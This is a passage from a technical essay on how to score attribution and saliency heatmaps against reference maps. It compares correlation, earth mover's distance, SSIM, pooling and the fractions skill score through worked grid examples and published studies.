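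Researchers who outline organs and cells in medical images have the same problem. They often use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of positions marked in both masks, divided by the total number of marks in the two masks. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) shows two predictions that follow the boundary of a structure very differently but have the same Dice coefficient. In the table, the Dice coefficient is 0.67 for each of the first two maps and 0.89 for each of the last two.

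### Is Pearson a measure of global spatial structure?

Researchers sometimes suggest that the correlation between heatmaps measures spatial structure. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) write that it captures how similar two maps are in "global spatial structure." They recorded where ten people looked in 33 images and asked AI models to predict where people would look. GPT-4o's predicted gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the actual maps.

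The word "global" is fair because every cell enters the formula, but "spatial structure" is only partly accurate. If the correlation is 1, the maps are identical except for scale and offset, so their shapes match. A low correlation doesn't mean that the structures differ, since the displaced block has the same shape and size as the true one and scores −0.04. At intermediate values, you can't tell from the score how the errors are arranged.

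Very different errors in position can produce the same correlation, as a simplified version of the gaze study shows. Wang and Vallejo blurred the human gaze maps with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and the AI maps with 60. If both maps consist of equally strong spots that lie far apart, even perfectly placed spots have a correlation of only about 0.8, because the widths differ. A score of 0.5 could then mean that every spot is about 65 pixels off, on images 1,536 pixels wide, so the AI map is roughly right about what attracts attention. It could also mean that five out of eight spots are exactly right and the other three are nowhere near where people looked, so the map misses over a third of what attracts attention.

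Blurring makes the correlation respond to distance, but only over a short range. When two isolated spots with the same blur are one standard deviation of that blur apart, the correlation is about 0.78. It falls to 0.37 at two standard deviations and 0.02 at four. Beyond that, all misses score practically the same again.

A test in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) may seem to contradict this. The test moves the area of interest in an explanation step by step away from its original position, and the reported distance between the original and shifted explanations grows steadily for all the measures tested. These include one based on Spearman correlation, which uses no more information about position than Pearson does.

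Whether correlation reflects the distance between two peaks probably depends on the maps. Suppose a map has ten cells in a row, with a peak in the first cell and values that decline with every step away from it. A second map has the same kind of peak elsewhere in the row. If the second peak is two cells from the first, the Spearman correlation between the maps is 0.88. At four cells it is 0.28, and at the far end it is −1. The score tracks distance here because each cell's value depends on how far the cell is from the peak. Correlation still ignores the cells' positions, so shuffling both maps in the same way would leave all three scores unchanged. In a heatmap whose background is zero or random noise, the background values don't depend on distance from the peak, and the score stops changing with distance once the spots no longer overlap.

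A prediction can also correlate highly with the ground truth and still get the structure wrong. Reinke and colleagues describe a task in which a model predicts the location of the protein fibrillarin in a small part of the cell nucleus. When researchers treated the task as reproducing an image, Pearson correlation was misleadingly high, but scores for outlining the structure were poor. Perhaps the model got the broad bright region right, which is enough for a high correlation, but missed the fine structure that biologists cared about.

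### When do near misses deserve credit?

One reason to be lenient is that many attribution maps are too coarse to be exact. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that maps from the last layers of a network are often only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. In a 7 × 7 map, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If an object fills one cell exactly, a map that highlights that cell has a correlation of 1, provided the researcher enlarges the map without smoothing. If the same object lies 16 pixels further right and down, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. Highlighting one of these cells then gives a correlation of 0.23, and highlighting all four gives 0.48. The score therefore depends more on where the object happened to be than on the quality of the attribution.

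Small displacements are common in finer maps too. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) examines networks that trace blood vessels in 3D scans. It measures how far the centres of bright blobs in the attribution maps are from the point whose prediction they explain. The median distance was 0.64 voxels (3D pixels) in one dataset and 0.20 in the other, and at least three quarters of the blobs in both were within one voxel. A few were much further away, which could mean that the network used nearby vessels as context or responded to something irrelevant. If the reference marked only that point, correlation would penalise a blob in the next voxel as much as one on the other side of the scan.

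The reference may also be in the wrong place. Correlation is symmetric, so if an annotator draws the 2 × 2 block one column too far to the right, a perfect attribution map scores 0.48. Bylinskii and colleagues note that eye trackers also have position errors, which is one reason researchers usually blur gaze data before comparing maps. For their 300 photographs, the blur was about 35 pixels. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) cautions that even a precise outline can leave out evidence that the model used. Credit for near misses would help if that evidence lies just outside the outline, but not if it lies far away in the background.

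Neighbouring cells can also be nearly interchangeable. Lee describes neighbouring locations with similar values as sharing and duplicating information. In the sea-temperature benchmark, two adjacent patches of ocean often warm together, so a scientist who wants to know which region drives a forecast may not care which patch the attribution map highlights. The choice does matter when checking whether the method describes the network correctly, because the network may use only one of them.

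When a decision depends on shape, a score must do more than give credit for near misses. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who checks the border of a mole for irregularities that suggest cancer. A blob over the mole is in the right place but doesn't show the shape of the mole's border, so it is useless to the dermatologist. Correlation would penalize the blob for its wrong cells, but it wouldn't distinguish a map with a falsely smooth border from one with the right outline and a few stray cells elsewhere. Judging shape requires a score that measures boundaries or distances directly, such as those in the next section.

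Sometimes researchers want an exact match of cells. On the silicon wafers that Jia and colleagues studied, a map that highlights the chip next to a failed one may wrongly mark a working chip as the source of the problem. Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes in their *Where's Waldo?* images to challenge coarse, blob-like maps, and scored the maps by cosine similarity, which is as strict about position as Pearson correlation. Exact matching also helps find programming errors. If the true contributions follow from a function that the researcher wrote, and the attribution map is consistently one pixel too far to the right, the likely cause is a mistake in the code that pads or resizes the map. A score that tolerates small shifts could hide this mistake.

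## Which measures take distance and neighbourhood into account?

A score can distinguish a near miss from a far one only if its formula uses the cells' positions. Earth mover's distance measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the reference. SSIM compares the maps window by window. Pooling merges neighbouring cells before an ordinary score is calculated. The fractions skill score, which comes from weather forecasting, compares the maps over neighbourhoods of several sizes. The table shows the results of all four for the displaced 2 × 2 block in the corner of a 10 × 10 grid.

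| Position of the copy | Earth mover's score | SSIM, separate 2 × 2 windows | Pearson after pooling 5 × 5 cells | Fractions skill score, 5 × 5 neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the true block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One column right | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.93 |
| One column right and one row down | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Two columns right | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Opposite corner | 0.11 | 0.92 | −0.33 | 0 |

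Earth mover's distance and the fractions skill score fall steadily as the copy moves away. With pooling, the score changes only once, between near and far copies. SSIM scores the copy in the opposite corner higher than the one shifted by one diagonal step.

### Location without distance

Mask scores such as the mass share check whether attribution lies inside the mask, but ignore how far away any attribution outside it is. The pointing game, which Baer includes in the time-series package, checks only whether the highest attribution lies inside the mask. The copy two columns off and the copy in the opposite corner therefore both score 0 on the mass share and the pointing game. None of the eight scores in Baer's package uses distance, so a peak one time step after the true window is as much of a miss as one at the far end of the series.

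Widening the mask by two cells before scoring would give the near miss a mass share of 1 and leave the far miss at 0. But the researcher has to choose the margin, and any attribution within it counts as much as attribution inside the original mask.

### Earth mover's distance

Think of the attribution map as heaps of earth and the reference map as holes with the same total volume. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If Pᵢ is cell i's share of the attribution, Qⱼ is cell j's share of the reference, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two cells and fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from i to j, then

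OT = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ, with fᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ fᵢⱼ = Pᵢ and Σᵢ fᵢⱼ = Qⱼ

OT stands for optimal transport. The two sums ensure that all the earth leaves the heaps and exactly fills every hole. For the copy two columns to the right, each cell holds a quarter of the total and has to move two columns, so the transport distance is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2. A block in the opposite corner has to move eight columns and eight rows, so the distance is √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3.

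To get a score between 0 and 1, researchers often use

score = 1 − OT / δ_max

where δ_max is the largest distance between any two cells. On this grid it is 9√2 = 12.7, so the near miss scores 0.84 and the far miss 0.11. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend a distance of this kind when the reference itself has position errors, since the score then declines gradually instead of dropping to zero.

Papers differ on whether a high or low score is best. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing attribution methods, uses the version above, where 1 is best. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports OT / δ_max, where 0 is best, so the near miss would score 0.16. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) reports both the plain distance, where 0 is best, and a measure called MIN, where 1 is best. An overlap score such as SIM complements the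 distance well because it measures how much attribution is in the wrong cells, while the distance measures how far away it is.

The normalised score also can't be compared directly across images. A miss of two cells scores 0.84 on a 10 × 10 grid but 0.98 on a 64 × 64 grid. The score also depends on where the true cells are. A uniform map scores about 0.5 if the true block is in the corner and 0.75 if it is in the centre, where no cell is very far away. With a central block, no map can score below about 0.5.

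#### Totals and signs

The calculation requires both maps to have non-negative values with the same total, so it discards the overall scale of the attributions and usually their signs. A map with every value a hundred times too large still scores 1. A map with every sign reversed also scores 1 if the researcher takes absolute values first. Moving the positive and negative parts separately would preserve the signs, but this fails if one of the maps has no negative values.

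In their 2023 benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give a version with a penalty for unequal totals. It moves only as much value as the smaller total, then adds the difference between the totals multiplied by the largest distance in the image. On raw values, this penalty can outweigh any displacement. Suppose each true cell has a value of 1. A map that puts the block in the right place but doubles its values has a surplus of 4, so its penalty is 4 × 12.7 = 51. A block with the right values in the opposite corner has a score of only 4 × 11.3 = 45. The penalty disappears if both maps are first turned into probability distributions, as the same paper recommends.

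#### Faint backgrounds and gaps between regions

Earth mover's distance heavily penalises attribution spread thinly over the whole image, because much of it must be moved a long way. Suppose a map marks the true corner block but spreads half of its total attribution evenly over the grid. Each block cell has 26 times the value of a background cell, so a viewer would see the block clearly, and the Pearson correlation is 1. The earth mover's score is only about 0.75, lower than the 0.84 for a clean block in the wrong place.

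It can also give a better score to a map that misses everything. Suppose the reference has two equally important true blocks, one in each top corner.

| Attribution map | Earth mover's score | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two blocks, exactly | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A block midway between them | 0.73 | −0.06 |

In the map with one correct block, half of the attribution has to move eight columns, so the average distance is 4 columns. Attribution in the middle has to move only 3.5 columns on average. If a face classifier relied on both eyes, this score could therefore rank a map of the bridge of the nose above a map of one eye, even though the nose map would mislead the user about what the classifier uses and the eye map would only be incomplete.

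#### Computing cost

The transport problem has one unknown for each pair of cells, which makes 10,000 for a 10 × 10 grid, 17 million for 64 × 64 and 2.5 billion for 224 × 224. A small mask makes the number much smaller, because cells with no demand drop out. Otherwise, researchers can shrink the maps first or use an approximation. Time series are much easier because the distance in one dimension is the sum of the absolute differences between the two running totals, which a program can calculate in one pass.

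### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) built a benchmark around the earth mover's score. Its images contain tetrominoes (four joined squares), and a classifier has to tell T-shaped from L-shaped ones or detect how the two are combined. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, each class has its own shape in a fixed place, added to the background.
- In the multiplicative task, the shape changes the strength of the background instead.
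- In the third task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the last task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task has three types of background: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and photographs from ImageNet. The smoothed noise and the photographs are harder because they contain structure that is unrelated to the class but that an attribution method may still highlight.

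The benchmark compares 16 attribution methods on trained classifiers, including a linear model and two types of neural network. It also scores maps made without a classifier, such as the output of edge filters, which mark sharp changes in brightness. In some settings, these filters score better than most of the attribution methods.

This result reflects badly on the attribution methods, because an edge filter would produce the same map whatever the model had learned. But the score probably favoured the filters. An outline lies close to the interior of its shape, so its attribution has to move only a short distance and the score stays high. A method that finds the shape but leaves faint noise across the image loses much more, as in the example with the thin background. In the task with two shapes, a map that places attribution between the true regions can also score well. The result is good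 evidence that a high earth mover's score doesn't require information about the model, and weaker evidence that the attribution methods had found nothing.

#### Why add a mass-in-mask score?

The mask in *XAI-TRIS* marks the whole shape, but a network may need only part of it, as with the Waldo shapes. A faithful map would then leave much of the shape unmarked, and the earth mover's distance would penalise it because some of its attribution would have to be moved to the rest of the shape. According to *EXACT*, a perfect score requires a map that covers the true cells evenly.

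The benchmark therefore adds the mass share, calculated from absolute values, where it is called importance mass accuracy. For example, suppose the true cells fill the top row of the 10 × 10 grid.

| Attribution map | Earth mover's score | Mass share |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost cell of the top row only | 0.65 | 1 |
| Whole second row | 0.92 | 0 |

If the model used only the leftmost cell, the first map is perfect and the second is entirely wrong, yet the earth mover's score rates the second higher. The mass share correctly rates the first higher. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses one minus this share as an error, and argues that false positives should receive the main penalty while omissions should be "largely ignored".

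Because the mass share ignores omissions, a map that marks only one cell of a row would still score 1 even if the model used the whole row. The mass share also doesn't depend on how far misplaced attribution is from the correct cells. Reporting it with the earth mover's score helps, because a high mass share and a low earth mover's score suggest an incomplete map, while a low mass share and a high earth mover's score suggest that the map marks cells close to the correct ones. Neither score measures whether the model relied on the omitted cells.

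### SSIM

Engineers developed SSIM, the structural similarity index, to predict how much damage people would see in a compressed or noisy photograph. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For one window of maps A and B, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂)] / [(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ and σ² are a map's mean and variance in the window, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² prevent division by zero, where L is the range of possible values. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare the means, and the second factors compare the patterns. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that part of the pattern comparison is the Pearson correlation within the window, apart from a small constant.

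SSIM uses positions mainly to decide which cells belong to the same window. If all cells in a window have equal weight, rearranging them the same way in both maps doesn't change the window's score. The standard implementation gives more weight to cells near the window's centre, but it still doesn't measure how far attribution has moved.

#### How a complete miss scores 0.92

If a window is empty in both maps, every mean, variance and covariance is 0. The formula becomes (C₁C₂) / (C₁C₂) = 1, so the window counts as a perfect match. Attribution maps often have large empty areas, which can dominate the average.

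The 10 × 10 grid divides into 25 separate 2 × 2 windows. If the copy is in the opposite corner, one window contains only the true block and another only the copy. With values of 0 and 1 and the usual constants, each of these two windows scores about 0.0001. The other 23 are empty and score 1, so the average is 0.92. A blank map scores higher, 0.96, because it differs from the reference in only one window.

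The copy one column right and one row down scores 0.84 because it straddles four windows and disagrees with the reference in all of them, so only 21 windows score 1. Sliding the window one cell at a time avoids this dependence on the window borders. However, with sliding 2 × 2 windows, the copy two columns right scores 0.88, lower than the 0.90 for the copy in the opposite corner. This is because some windows contain part of each block, and the two maps have opposite patterns there.

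#### Small values and the choice of range

SSIM can give a high score to a map that misses completely, but it can also give a very low score for a trivial error. Suppose an attribution map is exactly right except that each background cell is 0.02 instead of 0. The 24 background windows then score only 0.2 each, and the average falls to 0.23, although the map's Pearson correlation is 1. *Understanding SSIM* demonstrates the same oversensitivity with plain grey images. A tiny difference in brightness barely affects the score of two nearly white images but lowers it substantially for two nearly black ones. Most cells in an attribution map are near zero, like the pixels of a nearly black image, so this oversensitivity affects most of the map.

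The score also depends on L, which has a natural value for photographs but not for attributions. If a program assumes the photographic range of 255 while the maps run from 0 to 1, the constants are much larger than the terms computed from the maps, and the complete miss scores 0.99 instead of 0.92. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) found that common implementations also differ in other design choices. A paper that reports SSIM should at least state the range, the window and how it rescaled the maps.

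#### SSIM in practice

In *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes*, Echevarrieta-Catalan, Ribas-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) added units modelled on a type of brain cell to an image classifier. These units amplify strong signals and dampen weak ones. The researchers compared the classifier's Grad-CAM heatmaps for 2,982 photographs with maps of what people considered important. Average SSIM rose from 0.26 to 0.44, but Spearman correlation rose only from 0.370 to 0.378 and the Dice coefficient from 0.228 to 0.231. Empty areas may explain part of the larger rise in SSIM.

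The researchers explain that the added units suppress weak activations. Pushing weak background values closer to zero could raise SSIM a lot without changing the order of the cells much. The comparison isn't exact, though, because they chose the best settings separately for each score, so the rises in SSIM and Spearman come from different maps. Still, anyone who saw only the SSIM result would probably overestimate how much the heatmaps improved.

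SSIM can also mislead when researchers want a low score. In a randomisation test, they replace some of the model's learned weights with random ones and check whether the attribution map changes. A method whose maps stay similar fails, because it seems to ignore what the model learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise does very well on this test. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is 0, as it is for two unrelated noise maps. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.

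SSIM has one advantage over squared error. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) found that scores built like SSIM don't appear to reward a forecast for being fainter or smoother than reality. When two patterns are positively correlated, the formula favors equal variance. For tolerance to small shifts, *Understanding SSIM* mentions CW-SSIM, a variant that compares wavelet coefficients instead of pixel values.

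### Pooling

Pooling, which forecasters call upscaling, adds up or averages neighbouring cells in both maps and then applies an ordinary score to the larger cells. Ebert explains in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* that, under this method, a forecast counts as useful if it has the same average as the observations over the larger area. This makes sense for predicting how much rain will fall into a river's catchment, since it doesn't matter where in the catchment the rain falls.

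The result of pooling depends on the size of the new cells and the position of their borders. Pooling the 10 × 10 grid into 2 × 2 cells leaves both the near and far miss at a correlation of −0.04, because even the copy two columns away falls in a different cell from the true block. Pooling into 5 × 5 cells raises the near miss to 1. But if the true block were in columns 4 and 5 and the copy in columns 6 and 7, a border would separate them and the correlation would be −0.33, as low as for a copy in the opposite corner. Averaging over several grid positions would reduce this effect.

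Pooling can also erase a strong pattern in a signed map, because neighbouring contributions of +1 and −1 cancel. This is correct if the user wants to know a region's net contribution, but it hides the model's dependence on details within the region.

#### The superpixel experiment

By grouping cells before applying SHAP, Krell and colleagues also tested pooling. The square blocks, or superpixels, ranged from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 cells. To limit computing time, the researchers used four of the ten networks trained for each dataset.

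The correlation with the true contributions rose most when superpixels grew from 1 × 1 to 2 × 2, and it tended to rise more in datasets with stronger correlations between cells. The networks' maps also agreed better with each other after pooling. Krell and colleagues conclude that most of the differences lie within small neighbourhoods. A cell that matters in the true function has neighbours with nearly the same temperature, so a network can spread the contribution across the cell and its neighbours. The researchers therefore suggest looking at small superpixels, such as 2 × 2 or 3 × 3, to see what different networks have in common.

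This explanation is plausible, but the rise in correlation doesn't prove it. Pooling also averages out random errors, even if no attribution has moved to a neighbouring cell. Suppose the true contributions are so smooth that they hardly change within a block, and the attribution map equals the truth plus independent noise in every cell. If the noise has three times the variance of the truth, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.50. Averaging n × n cells divides the noise variance by n² but leaves the truth almost unchanged:

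| Block size | Noise variance relative to truth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Here too, the largest rise is from 1 × 1 to 2 × 2. The benchmark fits the assumption of a smooth ground truth fairly well, because neighbouring cells have similar temperatures and functions. Stronger correlations between cells make the ground truth smoother, so noise could also explain why the datasets with stronger correlations gained more.

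The errors in individual cells could help distinguish between the two explanations. If credit has moved to a neighbour, one cell has too little and the next has too much, so neighbouring errors tend to have opposite signs. Independent noise does not produce this pattern. Krell and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers could check this.

Whether a displacement is small also depends on what the map is used for. A 2 × 2 block in this benchmark is roughly 20° on a side, or over 2,000 km at the equator. A displacement within such a block may be a serious error for a scientist trying to identify which part of the Pacific drives a forecast. With the largest blocks, 8 × 8, only about ten remain on the whole map, so a single correlation can be high or low by chance.

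### The fractions skill score

The fractions skill score avoids having to choose a single block size. Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, developed it for detailed rain forecasts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Mark every cell above a threshold, such as 4 mm of rain, in both maps.
2. For each cell, calculate the fraction of marked cells in the n × n square around it.
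3. Compare the two maps of fractions, and repeat for larger values of n.

If O is the fraction in the observed map and M the fraction in the forecast, the score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(O − M)² / (ΣO² + ΣM²)

It is 1 if the fractions match everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. For single cells (n = 1), it equals the Dice coefficient. Because the squares overlap and are centred on every cell, there are no fixed borders as in pooling. For the displaced block, treating cells outside the grid as unmarked, the results are:

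| Neighbourhood | Two columns right | Opposite corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 15 × 15 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Roberts and Lean turn the series of scores into a distance by finding the neighbourhood size at which the score reaches 0.5 + f/2, where f is the fraction of the map with observed rain. They consider a forecast useful from that size upwards. The true block covers 4% of the grid, so the target is 0.52. The near miss reaches it between 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, while the far miss reaches it only when the neighbourhood is larger than the grid. In an idealised test with a narrow band of rain on a large map, the required width was about twice the displacement. For real summer storms over ten days, their 1 km weather model reached the target at about 40 to 70 km, which was about 10 to 20 km less than their 12 km model needed.

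For attribution maps, a result such as "accurate to about 20 pixels" would be easier to interpret than a correlation of 0.3. None of the attribution benchmarks described so far reports the fractions skill score, although its formula isn't specific to rain.

The main difficulty is the threshold, which removes all differences among the marked cells. A single positive threshold also ignores negative contributions, and attribution maps rarely have a natural threshold equivalent to 4 mm. Roberts and Lean sometimes mark a fixed percentage of cells in each map instead, such as the highest 5%, so that both maps have the same number of marked cells. This suits attribution methods with arbitrary units, and researchers can repeat it with several percentages and treat positive and negative values separately.

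Using percentages also prevents the score from rewarding excess. Antonio rewrites it as

FSS = 2(m_O m_M + r s_O s_M) / (m_O² + m_M² + s_O² + s_M²)

where m is the mean of a map's fractions, s their standard deviation and r the Pearson correlation between the two maps of fractions. Suppose r is 0.5 and both standard deviations equal m_O. A forecast with the right mean then scores 0.75, but one whose mean is 30% too high scores 0.77. Marking equally many cells in both maps removes this advantage.

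The double penalty doesn't disappear entirely either. With the same r and equal means, the score is highest when the forecast's fractions vary 0.65 times as much as the observed ones, so a map that is too smooth still has an advantage. Squared error would favour an even smoother map, with a ratio of 0.5. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) found that small-scale noise can also artificially raise the score at intermediate neighbourhood sizes, probably because scattered marks give many neighbourhoods roughly the right fraction without putting any mark in the right cell. Many attribution maps have this kind of noise, so researchers using the score should also test it on a map with noise added on purpose.

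## Does the choice of measure change the verdict?

One can easily construct maps on which two scores disagree. Whether the scores rank real attribution methods differently depends on the errors those methods make. Researchers can check by applying several scores to the same set of maps from those methods.

### Eight scores for gaze prediction

Bylinskii and colleagues analysed in detail how eight scores behave in a neighbouring field, saliency modelling. Saliency models predict where people will look in a picture, and researchers score the predicted heatmap against a map of human gaze. The reference maps came from 39 people who looked at each of 300 photographs for two seconds, enough time to look at four to six places. The viewers stayed attentive because they expected a memory test, though none took place.

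Six of the scores were Pearson correlation, SIM, Kullback-Leibler divergence, earth mover's distance, AUC and NSS. The other two, shuffled AUC and information gain, correct for people's tendency to look at the middle of a picture. Shuffled AUC takes its unimportant pixels from places where people looked in other photographs. Information gain measures how much better a map predicts gaze than a central blob does.

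In a deletion test, the researchers set randomly chosen above-average pixels in the reference maps to 0 and compared the results with the originals. To put the scores on one scale, they expressed each loss as a percentage of the gap between the best possible score and the score of a uniform map. For Pearson correlation, the best score is 1 and a uniform map scores 0, so a drop to 0.85 is a loss of 15%.

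| Score | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Pearson | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| NSS | 19% | 34% | 52% |
| SIM | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| Information gain | 114% | 237% | 352% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 122% | 270% | 391% |

Earth mover's distance hardly changes because attribution from neighbouring pixels only has to move a short way to fill the scattered holes. It would have changed more if the researchers had deleted one whole region. A map that has lost a quarter of its salient pixels already scores worse than a uniform map on Kullback-Leibler divergence and information gain, because a 0 counts as a prediction that nobody will look there. Bylinskii and colleagues consider this heavy penalty appropriate for detection tasks, where missing a target has serious consequences.

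They also moved a predicted spot away from the true one in artificial maps. Once the spots no longer overlapped, earth mover's distance kept getting worse while the other scores stayed the same. When people had looked at several places, earth mover's distance gave a better score to a prediction between those places than to one that captured only some of them, as with the two corner blocks in the previous section. The other scores were better for the partial match.

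Earth mover's distance ranks saliency models fairly similarly to several other scores, although these tests might suggest otherwise. The researchers ranked the models in a public benchmark by each score and calculated the Spearman correlation between every two rankings. For Pearson, NSS, AUC, SIM and earth mover's distance, these correlations were between 0.76 and 0.98. The paper is inconsistent about SIM, which it also lists among the scores that rank models differently. If the models' scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that two scores disagree about the order of roughly 6% of the pairs of models, and 0.76 means 22%.

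This is good evidence that a score can ignore distance without changing a ranking much. Kullback-Leibler divergence, information gain and shuffled AUC, which also ignore distance, did produce different rankings, but because of how they treat zeros and the center of the image.

Taking spatial distance into account doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to human judgement either. Bylinskii and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose which of two saliency maps looked more like the reference. The resulting ranking of models was closest to the rankings by NSS, Pearson and SIM, and furthest from those by Kullback-Leibler divergence and earth mover's distance. Human judgements of similarity aren't the standard for attribution maps, but this result is a reason not to assume that earth mover's distance is right whenever it disagrees with correlation.

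### Would attribution methods be ranked alike?

Bylinskii and colleagues give two reasons why earth mover's distance agreed with the other scores. Like the other scores, it rewards models that favour the middle of the picture. Also, when the models of the time were wrong, they often missed completely instead of being slightly off. The researchers caution that this may change as models improve.

The 2 × 2 block on the 10 × 10 grid can make the second reason more precise. Suppose three methods place the block exactly right in some cases, two columns off in others, and in the opposite corner in the rest.

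| Method | Exactly right | Two columns off | Opposite corner | Mean Pearson | Mean earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Both scores rank A above B, because A and B make the same kind of error and differ only in how often they make it. The scores would also agree if every method missed by two columns. They rank C differently, because C is rarely exact but never far off. The scores therefore agree when all methods miss by similar distances, even if they don't miss completely.

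Attribution methods differ more in this respect. Grad-CAM tends to produce a broad blob near the right place, while gradient methods give sharp maps with noise scattered over the image. A comparison between such methods could easily depend on whether the score uses distance. A comparison between similar methods, such as those that multiply the input by some version of the gradient, probably depends on it less.

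Two details of the gaze study also brought the scores closer together. Blurring the gaze data made Pearson correlation less sensitive to small shifts. To save computing time, the researchers also shrank the maps to 1/32 of their size before calculating earth mover's distance, so a shift of a few pixels hardly affected it. With a sharp mask at full resolution, small shifts would lower the correlation more, and the two scores would differ more.

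### Tests that every measure passes

Another way to choose a measure is to test whether it responds sensibly to known changes. Thomas Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, does this with tests from an earlier paper, *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020). That paper trains several networks on overlapping parts of a dataset and tests whether their explanations of an image are more alike when both networks classify it correctly than when only one does. This comparison requires a measure of distance between two attribution maps.

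The candidates included Spearman correlation, squared differences, the Dice coefficient, SSIM and Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance. Besides running the displacement test described earlier, the researchers added increasingly strong noise to a map, with 50 repetitions at each level. Every measure passed both tests, although SSIM and the squared-difference measure varied more between repetitions. The researchers kept the absolute value of Spearman correlation, partly because the Dice coefficient was unstable and Wasserstein distance took a lot of computing time.

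That is a reasonable choice for comparing groups of explanations, where a measure only has to be larger for less similar maps. But two measures can pass both tests and still rank maps differently, because they may give different weight to noise and displacement. In the earlier grid examples, the correct block on a faint background scores better under Pearson correlation, while the clean block two columns off scores better under earth mover's distance. Taking the absolute value also has the drawback that a map with the order of its cells reversed counts as a perfect match.

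*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar task, measuring how much attributions change when the input is slightly disturbed, but it uses Spearman and Kendall for tables and SSIM for images, because images are "inherently spatial". Accounting for spatial structure is justified, but SSIM uses position mainly to group cells into windows. It is also hard to tell whether explanations are more stable for tables or for images, because the two results are on different scales.

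### Attribution methods compared with human gaze

A study similar to the gaze study, but much smaller, exists for attribution maps. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) scored seven attribution methods on 50 images from SALICON, a collection of everyday scenes in which people pointed with a mouse at what caught their attention. The methods' rankings by Pearson and by SIM had a Spearman correlation of only 0.61, which is not statistically significant for seven methods.

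Pearson correlation and SIM gave similar rankings. Both put the same two methods first and second, and they ordered only 5 of the 21 pairs of methods differently. Three of those pairs involve Grad-CAM, which was fourth by Pearson and last by SIM. The order of the five methods with the lowest SIM averages is uncertain, because those averages were all between 0.37 and 0.40 and, with 50 images, each has a standard error of about 0.01.

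Changing the property being measured had a much larger effect. Xu-Darme and colleagues also calculated Average Increase, which tests faithfulness by measuring how often the model becomes more confident when the less important parts of the image are masked. Its ranking of the methods correlated at −0.86 with their ranking by Pearson agreement with gaze, so the methods that best matched human attention tended to do worst on this test.

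#### Four scores that split into pairs

Ayyar and colleagues applied four scores to seven attribution methods, first on the photographs of Mexican buildings and then on 1,000 SALICON images. Their published averages give the following rank correlations between the scores:

| Scores compared | Buildings | SALICON |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson and SIM | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AUC and NSS | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Pearson and AUC | 0.96 | −0.05 |
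| Pearson and NSS | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| SIM and AUC | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| SIM and NSS | 0.89 | 0.04 |

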